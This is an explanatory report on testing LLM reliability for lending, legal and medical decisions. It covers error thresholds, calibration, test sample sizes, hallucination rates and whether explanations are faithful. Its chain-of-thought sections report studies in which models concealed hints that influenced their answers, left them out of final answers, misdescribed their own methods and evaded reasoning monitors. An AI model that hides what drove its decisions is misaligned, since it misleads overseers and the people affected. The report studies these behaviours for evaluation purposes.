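Once the bank has put a cost on an error, it can work out which cases to automate. Let p be the chance that the system's answer to a case is wrong, E the cost of an error and R the cost of having a person review the case. Answering automatically costs p × E on average, and deferring (passing the case to a person) costs R. Automation is cheaper when p × E < R, so the rule is:

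answer automatically only if p < R / E

If a review costs €8 and a wrongful refusal costs €2,000, the bank should review any case with a chance of error above 8 / 2,000, or 0.4%. At a 1% chance of error, letting the system answer would cost €20 on average, which is more than the review. At 0.1%, it would cost only €2. The confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks follows the same reasoning. An error limit of 0.4% corresponds to 99.6% confidence and a penalty of 249 points for each wrong answer.

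The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they miss one in five, review is worth less and the threshold rises to 8 / (2,000 × 0.8), or 0.5%. The rule also assumes that the bank has enough reviewers. At 10,000 cases a day, deferring 5% means 500 reviews a day, which take 83 hours at ten minutes each.

The €2,000 figure is a judgement, and the threshold depends on whose losses it includes. A bank that counts only the compensation it expects to pay will automate more than one that counts the house purchase its customer lost. If the full harm is €20,000, the threshold falls to 0.04%. The rule also treats each case separately, although a faulty update that wrongly refuses 5,000 people overnight is worse than 5,000 unrelated errors over ten years. Nor does it account for errors that the law forbids regardless of the cost of preventing them. For example, a bank cannot justify refusing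 applicants because of their ethnicity by showing that checks would have cost more than the resulting claims.

Demir tested this trade-off on US case law. Each of the 5,314 test items paired a passage from a court opinion with several possible holdings (statements of what a cited case decided), and the model had to pick the right one. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct response was "none of these". Six LLMs, mostly small and cheap, picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items, depending on the model.

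Demir then added a check by a decision model, a type of system introduced in September 2026 that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. The combined system accepted an answer from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only if the decision model chose the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 100 items, that is nine fewer wrong citations and about ten more unnecessary reviews, so the check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least slightly worse than an unnecessary review.

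When Demir set the cost of a wrong citation at ten times the cost of a review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. Demir calls these cost values illustrative and knows of no measured cost ratio for legal research. The lender's ratio is 250, so with models of this quality the lender would probably review nearly everything.

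### Calibration

The deferral rule requires an estimate of the chance of error in each case, which can differ from the average over all cases. A system that errs in 0.3% of applications overall may err in 5% of those from self-employed people. One way to estimate the chance of error in a given case is to use the model's own confidence, if it is calibrated. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers to which it assigns a 90% probability are right.

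To measure this, testers sort answers into bands by stated probability and compare the average probability in each band with the share of right answers. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the expected calibration error. Demir trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a decision model's probabilities, and its calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.025. The remaining average gap of 2.5 percentage points is still six times the lender's entire error limit. To check whether answers given a 99.6% probability are right 99.6% of the time, the lender needs a large number of cases in that narrow band.

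A calibrated model can still be useless for deferral. If a system is right 97% of the time and gives every answer a probability of 97%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the bank cannot tell which cases to review. The probabilities also have to separate good answers from bad ones. Demir measured how well the decision models' probabilities separated items with a right holding from items without one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the values ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. Demir also cites an audit in which one decision model's confidence stayed high even when it received no relevant information.

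Artificial Analysis combines both qualities in a "Decision Score". A model earns 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²) points per question. Here p is the probability the model gives its chosen answer, and c is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 60% confidence earns 32 points, and one given with 99% confidence earns about 1. The score equals the average payoff, across every possible confidence threshold, of answering questions above the threshold and routing the rest elsewhere. A firm uses only one threshold, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model would work for a lender that automates only decisions above 99.6% confidence.

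The bank can sort its past cases into bands by confidence, count the errors in each band, and automate only the bands where the evidence shows that the error rate is within the limit. Conformal prediction is a more formal way to set a confidence threshold from past cases.

### How many test cases a limit needs

Suppose the bank tests 300 cases and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it were 1%, the bank would see no errors in 300 cases about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049), and less often at any higher rate. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound. In general, when n independent cases produce no errors, this bound is about 3/n. An error limit of 1% therefore requires about 300 cases without an error, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

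For the lender's 0.4%, the bank needs about 750 clean cases. If it finds errors, it needs more:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound, roughly | Cases needed to support 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 750 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 1,190 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 1,580 |
| 6 | 11.8 / n | 2,960 |

A larger test can be a better choice than the smallest one because it is less likely to reject a good system. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass a test of 750 cases with no permitted errors only 47% of the time. It would pass a test of 3,000 cases with six permitted errors about 97% of the time. The bank has to fix the number of cases and permitted errors in advance, because a team that keeps adding cases until the result looks good could eventually pass a system that exceeds the error limit.

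In the lender's earlier test, 970 of 1,000 answers were correct. The observed error rate was 3%, but the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of about 4%.

A short test without errors is little proof of a low error rate, as a result from Das and colleagues illustrates. The GPT-5 system described above made no unsupported claims in its answers to eight GDPR questions that contained a false assumption. With only eight questions, the exact upper bound on the error rate is 31%. When a legal expert then wrote 26 new questions of this type, the system gave faulty answers to 31% of them.

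Independent test cases are hard to produce. If the bank generates 3,000 test applications by changing the names and amounts in 30 templates, it has closer to 30 independent cases. The reference answers also need to be accurate. When the limit is 0.1%, a reviewer who mislabels one case in 200 makes errors at five times the rate allowed for the system.

### Work that takes many steps

An LLM processing a single loan file may have to complete many steps, such as finding the payslip, reading the income, converting it to a monthly figure and listing existing debts. If each of 20 steps is 99% reliable and their errors are independent, all 20 succeed about 82% of the time (0.99^20).

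If errors at different steps are not independent, the whole chain may succeed more or less often than a calculation assuming independence predicts. If the same few illegible files cause every error, the chain could succeed up to 99% of the time. If no two errors fall in the same file, it succeeds only 80% of the time. Some errors also cause others, as when a misread income makes every later calculation wrong.

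For a workflow of 20 independent steps to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to be about 99.95% reliable, and showing that would take about 6,000 error-free cases per step. Testing the whole workflow takes far fewer cases, since 300 error-free runs from start to finish support the same 1% limit. Testing the steps separately still helps find where a failed run went wrong.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results for GDP.pdf, a benchmark that scores whole tasks this way. It consists of 100 long professional documents with 1,275 expert-written criteria, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. In September the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 33.2% of tasks. Tasks have about 13 criteria on average, so a model that independently met each one 92% of the time would score about the same.

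### Choosing and repeating the test cases

Since an LLM can give different answers to the same question, the bank should run at least some cases several times. Repeats show which cases get inconsistent answers, but they do not enlarge the sample, so running 300 applications ten times still gives a sample of 300. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 3,000 questions in its factual recall test once, and repeats a 40-question physics test five times.

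Customers also phrase the same question in many ways. Artificial Analysis has a test that moves or rewords the options, or negates the question, and gives a model zero on an item if its preferred answer changes. The lender could do the same by asking whether to approve an application and then whether to refuse it, or by putting the bank statement before the payslip. The lender should also include questions with false assumptions, because real customers ask them. One of the GDPR questions asked how the regulation requires companies to submit assessments to a public registry, but it doesn't require this.

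Results by subgroup often differ widely. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that an annotator checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in their exam answers and marked 66.9% of the precedents as hallucinated, but only 14.8% of the laws. A firm that saw only the combined rate would overestimate the risk in statutory work and badly underestimate it in case law. The group with the highest error rate also depends on the system. In the civil-law test by Das and colleagues, one system that used the small Llama 3.1 model gave faulty answers to 80% of citizens' questions and 26% of legal experts' questions. With GPT-5 and the same search method, the figures were 3% and 12%.

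Each subgroup needs its own sample. To support a 1% error limit separately for ten groups of applicants, the bank needs 300 error-free cases from each, or 3,000 in total.

A high score may also reflect memory if the test's questions and answers were in the model's training text. Demir checked for this by hiding the names and citations of the cases, which lowered scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. But when given only a case's citation, the strongest models picked its holding about three times in four, against one in five by chance. The models had learned much of the case law in training, but their scores depended little on recognising the case.

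Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on public and private questions from its recall test and found an average difference of 0.2 points, so leakage seems to have had little effect on that test. Even so, the firm has moved most of its main index to private questions. A bank's test is less exposed to leakage because the bank's own files are not on the internet. But the bank can still spoil its test by adjusting the system's instructions after studying the failures and then retesting on the same cases. Reserving a set of cases that the developers never see avoids this.

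### Measured error rates

The firm's recall test shows how often current models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) described the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including business, law and health. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right.

In October 2026, this rate was 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's two Gemini 4 models had far lower rates. The last column below and the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from the published accuracy and net scores.

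| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

The best model depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a person handles every question that a model gets neither right nor wrong. Out of 100 questions, Argon leaves about 50 to the person and gets 2 wrong, while Fable leaves 9 and gets 12 wrong. Argon is therefore cheaper if a wrong answer costs more than about four reviews. These figures are for factual recall, so they apply more to a chatbot that answers unaided than to one that receives the relevant policy document with each question.

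In law, a 2025 Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research tools that retrieve legal sources. Demir reports that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives the study's figure for GPT-4 as 43%, so retrieval reduced hallucinations, but by much less than vendors had implied.

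Later studies show no clear decline in error rates. Demir cites a 2026 study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. Das and colleagues tested systems using GPT-5 and older models in 2026 and found at least one unsupported claim in 8% to 48% of answers. None of these studies retested the commercial products that the Stanford team examined, so they don't show whether those products have improved.

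Das and colleagues conclude that their results carry over to new questions, which is true of some broad patterns, such as the weakness of the Llama systems. But the system with the lowest rate of faulty answers on the civil-law benchmark, 8.3%, gave faulty answers to 33.8% of the civil-law questions that an outside expert wrote. A law firm that relied on the benchmark result to choose this system would have greatly underestimated its error rate on the expert's questions.

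Demir cites a 2026 comparison in which most models struggled to recognise that the correct answer to a medical question was missing from the options. The FDA's August discussion paper focuses more on what to compare a product with. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the standard might be a panel of qualified clinicians or the median clinician in practice. After an exam-style test, a product might also go through a "shadow deployment", running alongside real care.

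Comparing the product with clinicians is fairer than demanding perfection, but it requires large samples. Suppose the product errs in 2% of 1,000 cases and clinicians err in 3% of another 1,000. The difference of one percentage point has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the test does not establish that the product is better. Clinicians and the product may also make different kinds of error, so one could cause more harm than the other even at the same error rate.

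In finance, Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, asked models whether passages from company reports met accounting requirements. Auditors at PwC Germany supplied the reference answers. GPT-4 did best overall, with an average score of 59% on 120 German requirements and 72% on 100 international ones. (The score, micro-F1, takes account of both missed cases and false alarms.)

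GPT-4 is long out of date, but its results still illustrate the problem with reporting accuracy alone. In the international sample, the right answer was "no" for 82 of the 100 requirements, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 82% of the time and would have beaten GPT-4's average score. Any firm that reports accuracy should also report what such a trivial rule would achieve on the same cases.

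### Retesting when the model changes

Test results apply only to the version tested, and vendors replace versions often. When Google moved from Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon, accuracy on the recall test rose by ten percentage points, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 4% to 11%. OpenAI's hallucination rate rose from 50% to 59% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it left out key facts more often. A bank that uses an LLM to summarise files would want to know about such omissions before upgrading.

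A model's results also depend on its settings. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. A vendor's own published figures can change too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI raised some of its published test results for GPT-6 Astra and kept changing others after the launch.

The bank should therefore fix the model version in its contract where the vendor allows it, require notice of changes, and rerun the full test before switching versions. It should also compare the two versions case by case. If the new version corrects 20 old errors and makes 20 new ones, the error rate stays the same, but the new errors may all be wrongful refusals. Even if the model stays the same, applicants, products and the bank's rules change, so the bank should regularly add recent cases to the test set.

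## What an explanation shows and what it leaves unproved

A bank can measure how often its system goes wrong by testing it on past cases. But a refused applicant, or an examiner reviewing the refusal, usually wants to know why the system refused that particular application. An LLM can produce plausible reasons for almost any answer, right or wrong, so the bank has to decide how much to rely on those reasons as evidence.

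A firm may have explained an output, verified it, done both or done neither.

| | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | A loan refusal for which an officer has recalculated the debt ratio from current documents, and engineers have established that the model used the same figures | A loan refusal that engineers have traced to the income on a payslip, although nobody has checked whether the payslip is current |
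| Not explained | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a computer has checked but which is too long for a person to follow | The Air Canada chatbot's reply at the moment Moffatt read it |

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. Mathematicians can still rely on the theorem, because the program checks each step and does not depend on Claude being right.

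The bank with the out-of-date payslip has the opposite problem. The explanation of how the model reached its refusal is accurate, and staff can follow every step, but the refusal is still wrong.

### Scores for parts of the input

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. SHAP, a popular method, calculates these scores using a formula from game theory. Suppose a lending system uses only monthly debt payments and monthly income, and refuses 20% of all applicants. If engineers change everyone's payments to one applicant's $1,720 but keep their incomes the same, the system refuses 50%. If they change only the incomes, to that applicant's $4,000, it refuses 30%. If they change both, it refuses everyone.

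The payments therefore raise the refusal rate by 30 percentage points when engineers insert them first (from 20% to 50%) and by 70 points when they insert them second (from 30% to 100%). SHAP averages the two and gives the payments a score of 50. The same calculation gives income a score of 30. The two scores add up to the 80-point difference between the average applicant and this one.

These scores don't refer to the bank's policy. A system that applied a 35% debt limit by mistake would also refuse this applicant, and might well rank the payments first. An attribution would be evidence that the refusal is correct only if it showed that the system combined the right figures in the way the policy requires. It would be quicker to check the refusal directly by dividing 1,720 by 4,000 and comparing the result with the policy's limit.

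Attributions may not reveal much about the system. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) starts with all the decision functions that a system might be using, as far as the recipient knows. Seeing the system's answer in one case rules out some of them, and seeing the explanation may rule out more. The paper calls the explanation informative if the remaining functions can sort a random sample of other cases in fewer ways than before. For example, attribution scores are uninformative if an applicant who sees them still cannot rule out any pattern of approvals and refusals for other people.

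Günther and colleagues prove that, by this definition, SHAP scores are uninformative when the system could be any decision tree, a program that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The scores are informative if the recipient knows that the tree has only a few levels. The researchers find the same pattern for several other methods, including counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the answer.

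The proofs cover data in tables, so they do not apply directly to an LLM that reads letters and payslips. They also concern what a recipient can conclude with certainty, whereas an engineer looking for a fault can use a hint. But a bank that has to defend a refusal needs stronger evidence, and it can rarely show that its LLM is a simple function.

Some attributions come with a formal guarantee, such as those in Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*. The guarantee covers how stable the model's answer is under small changes to the input, not whether the answer is true.

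### A model's written reasoning

Many LLMs write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before their final answer, and doing so often improves the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that, without further tests, nobody should treat this text as a record of how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like one. The paper sets four conditions for calling a chain of thought faithful.

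Suppose the lender's model writes: "Payments are $1,720 and income is $4,000. The ratio is 43% and the limit is 40%. Decline." The steps have to be causally relevant, so if engineers change 43% to 33% and the model still declines, that step did not affect the decision. The answer has to depend on the reasoning and not on something else, such as a remark the model copied from the file. The reasoning has to be complete, so it falls short if the applicant's postcode also affected the decision. It also has to be sound, meaning it follows the relevant standards of arithmetic, logic or law.

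Soundness doesn't fit neatly with the other conditions. Barez and colleagues concede that a model can itself reason incorrectly, and an accurate record of its bad arithmetic is still faithful. But soundness bears most directly on whether the refusal is correct, and an officer can check it with a calculator, without knowing anything about the model.

Models can fail these conditions even when their answers are right. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 in the next step without comment. They also cite an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used a kind of lookup table for "something near 36" plus "something near 60". When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school of adding digits and carrying.

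Researchers often assume such descriptions are accurate. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% had a method or safety argument that depended on the reasoning being a true account. This was the case for 14 of the 35 medical papers and 3 of the 13 law and finance papers, though 13 papers are too few to establish a rate.

### Planting a hint and counting disclosures

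Researchers usually do not know what caused a model's answer, so they plant a cause and see whether the model reports it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a typical procedure:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Count the hint as influential if the model switches to the hinted option.
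4. Have a judge, usually another LLM, read the reasoning in those cases and decide whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. If 100 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning for 60 of them mentions the hint, the rate is 60%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. The models then tended to pick that letter for the new question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to Barez and colleagues, and the models justified their wrong answers in detail without mentioning the pattern.

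Those models lacked the long training in step-by-step reasoning that later ones received. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six types of hint to test two models that had received it. When a hint influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young recounts that the unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so a detailed justification was not a sign that the model had disclosed the hint.

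Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models whose developers publish the model files. Across 498 questions, hints in the text changed 10,276 answers, about a third of those they could have changed. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied widely by type of hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged when influential |
|---|---|
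| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this option as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

A bank's files often contain an earlier decision or a senior colleague's opinion. The models disclosed the influence of comparable hints least often.

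These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Judging the same outputs by a second method raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and moved one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from seventh place to first. Some answer switches may also have been due to chance, since Young ran each question only once with each hint and models can vary their answers without any hint. A supplier's claim that its model's reasoning is "90% faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier also states the hints, judging method and definition it used.

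Users may not see the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress these mentions, although a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a firm that stores only final answers loses most mentions of the hint.

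### Influences that arrive in documents

The multiple-choice tests put the hint in the user's message. In a lending system, the hint would more likely be in an email or note that the system retrieves from a file. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested how the hint's location affects disclosure in 15 open models. They gave each model a question on which people disagree, along with evidence of the user's leanings, such as political ones. The evidence came either in the user's message or through a tool that the model appeared to have called. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

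Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention of the hint. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Their main measure, unverbalised adoption, is the share of all cases in which the answer follows the preference and the reasoning records no such decision:

unverbalised adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

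If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those record the decision, unverbalised adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when identical text came from the user. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between user and tool in only seven. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

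The questions were about opinions, so the rates do not apply directly to loan decisions. But the direction of the result is consistent, and it is a concern for a bank because its system would get most of its information about an applicant from retrieved documents.

The tests also leave out many of the most widely used models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish and found that none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Such a set would need to cover reasoning a model makes up to fit an answer it has already chosen, text that helps the model calculate without describing the calculation, and content hidden in the choice of words. OpenAI reported in September that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

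### What written reasoning is still good for

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with false ones. A model performs a vast number of operations at once, so any readable summary has to omit most of them. In some models, more than half of the reasoning classed as unfaithful under hint tests was faithful by other measures. When the researchers let models generate more reasoning, the models acknowledged hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

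This is a good argument against treating a missing hint as proof that the whole text is invented, but it is less reassuring for a lender. If an otherwise faithful account leaves out only the applicant's ethnicity, it omits the factor that matters most legally.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge explanations by whether they help someone predict what the model will do next. They asked 18 models to make predictions about people, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave, and to explain each answer. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar person who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

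gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning every predicting model that read them predicted the next answer incorrectly.

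A model whose explanations let readers predict its answers can still perform badly on the task. If a model diagnosed heart disease from age alone and its explanations accurately described this, a reader could predict its next answer perfectly but would have no reason to believe it.

Written reasoning also seems to be more trustworthy on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that a model may keep writing long after reaching its answer. Comparing a ratio with a 40% limit is easy for a current model, so the written steps may reveal least about what caused routine decisions.

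A bank that suspects a particular cause can test it by editing the file and running it again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran tests like this at scale. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code produces in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigators renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts, which showed that the names had been causing it. A full investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2. By contrast, three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not make an AI investigator better at predicting the effect of such edits.

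The lender could likewise change only the postcode in a refused application and run each version 30 times. If refusals drop sharply with the new postcode, the postcode affects the decision, whatever reasons the model wrote down. The test does not establish which decision is correct. Written reasoning is evidence of that only if the reader can check each step outside the model, against the payslip, the policy or the rules of arithmetic. The reader can then use the reasoning as a checklist, even if the model did not reach its answer that way.

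### Cited sources

A citation is the easiest kind of explanation to check. Suppose a policyholder asks whether the insurer covers damage from a burst pipe, and an LLM answers yes and cites clause 4.2 on escaping water. A claims handler can open the policy and read the clause. It supports the answer only if it is in the version this customer bought, its wording matches what the model attributes to it, and it applies to this event. For the answer to be correct, there must also be no other clause that removes the cover.

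The handler can settle most of this by reading one paragraph, which is enough to prove that the policy contains a promise. The last condition requires searching the whole document for exceptions, because an exclusion for homes left empty for 60 days might appear 30 pages later. The Air Canada chatbot linked to a real page that contradicted its reply.

A citation also does not guarantee that the model followed the source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested how models reasoned about what it terms opposing sources. In 65% of the reasoning texts from a Claude Sonnet model, the model argued that the supplied source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without saying so. An insurer's model could likewise cite the right clause but answer from its general knowledge of insurance, so someone has to compare the answer with the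 clause.

### When explanations help people decide

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld generalize from this difference between kinds of explanation in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They count it as helping only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which they call complementary performance.

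In their main example, an AI is asked whether a maze has a way through and answers yes. Without more information, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds and reject it if it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the answer but not refute it, since a faulty route does not prove that the maze has no way through.

Being able to check a tool's answers can greatly improve accuracy. Suppose a legal research tool is right 90% of the time and a lawyer working alone is right 80% of the time. Without a way to check, the lawyer can accept every answer and be right 90% of the time. If the lawyer can recognise each wrong answer and redo only those, the expected accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 98%. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that checking is perfect and that the questions the tool gets wrong are no harder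 than the others.

Highlighting parts of a text lets a reader verify some AI answers but not others. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted article, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it labels a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader learns what influenced the label but not whether it is correct, because the critic may call the film terrible elsewhere in the review.

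Fok and Weld tabulate 29 experiments from earlier research, covering tasks such as lending, fraud detection and sepsis treatment. They judge that the AI's explanation enabled verification in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

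The pattern is striking, but it partly reflects how the explanations were classified, which happened after the results were known. The paper counts written reasons as enabling verification in some tasks with long documents but not in others. Five successes are also weak support for a general rule. The evidence would be more convincing if someone classified a new set of explanations before running the experiments.

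Explanations can also lead people to over-rely on an AI. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which explanations made people trust an AI's recommendation more whether or not it was right, in some cases regardless of the explanation's quality. In other experiments, explanations improved people's accuracy, but the AI alone was far more accurate than the people alone and still more accurate than the two together. The improvement may only mean that the explanations persuaded people to defer to the AI. Where the AI makes more errors than the person, persuading the person to defer lowers accuracy.

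On this view, faithfulness matters little to someone judging a single answer. A pharmacist who can recalculate a dose from the patient's weight does not need to know how the model found it, while a complete and faithful list of the model's numerical settings would be useless at the bedside. The argument also supports the FDA's condition that a clinician be able to review the basis of a recommendation.

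Many regulated decisions depend on predictions that an explanation cannot verify. A bank officer can check that an applicant's debt ratio is 43%, but no explanation will let the officer verify in advance that the applicant would default. For such predictions, the bank has to rely on the model's measured reliability.

### The dispute over explanations made afterwards

SHAP scores and many other explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure creates them after the system has produced its output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on them. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation is simpler than the system it describes and must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the system in every respect could replace it. She recommended using a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules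 or a points table.

The logic shows that a simplified account will fail in some cases, but not that it is useless or that it will fail in the case at hand. A street map, for example, omits most details but can still guide a driver home. But when an applicant is refused, nobody can tell from the explanation alone whether it fails in their case.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) answers that patients and colleagues rely on doctors' explanations even though these often do not match how the doctors reached their judgements. It cites an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions with an AI's help. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI also highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had influenced it. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

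That result is evidence against rejecting all post-hoc methods. It may also fit Fok and Weld's theory, since a radiologist can check the highlighted patch for a lesion, while a loan officer who learns that "income" scored 30 has nothing comparable to check.

Hatherley and colleagues make measured claims for these methods. They acknowledge studies in which empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones, and others in which explanations made people more inclined to defer to a machine or made the person and machine together perform worse than they did without explanations. They recommend having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's, among other countermeasures, and providing evidence of how reliable the system is. Their comparison with human experts is weaker, because a hospital can question a doctor, and a doctor can lose a licence for misleading a patient,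 but nobody answers for a saliency map unless the hospital appoints someone.

Rudin's remedy is difficult to apply to language. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares Rudin's objections and adds that a person who disputes a SHAP score is disputing an approximation, not the system that made the decision. But Leonelli also points out that nobody can replace an LLM with a decision tree. That holds for reading a bundle of letters and payslips, which no short list of rules can do, but not for every decision that follows. Once the income and debts are known, a fixed program can apply the bank's 40% limit.

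### Laws that require reasons

The law requires reasons for some decisions, however accurate the decisions are. The main American rule for lenders, which long predates LLMs, comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failing score. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender must disclose a factor it relied on even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, but need not explain how the factor counted against them.

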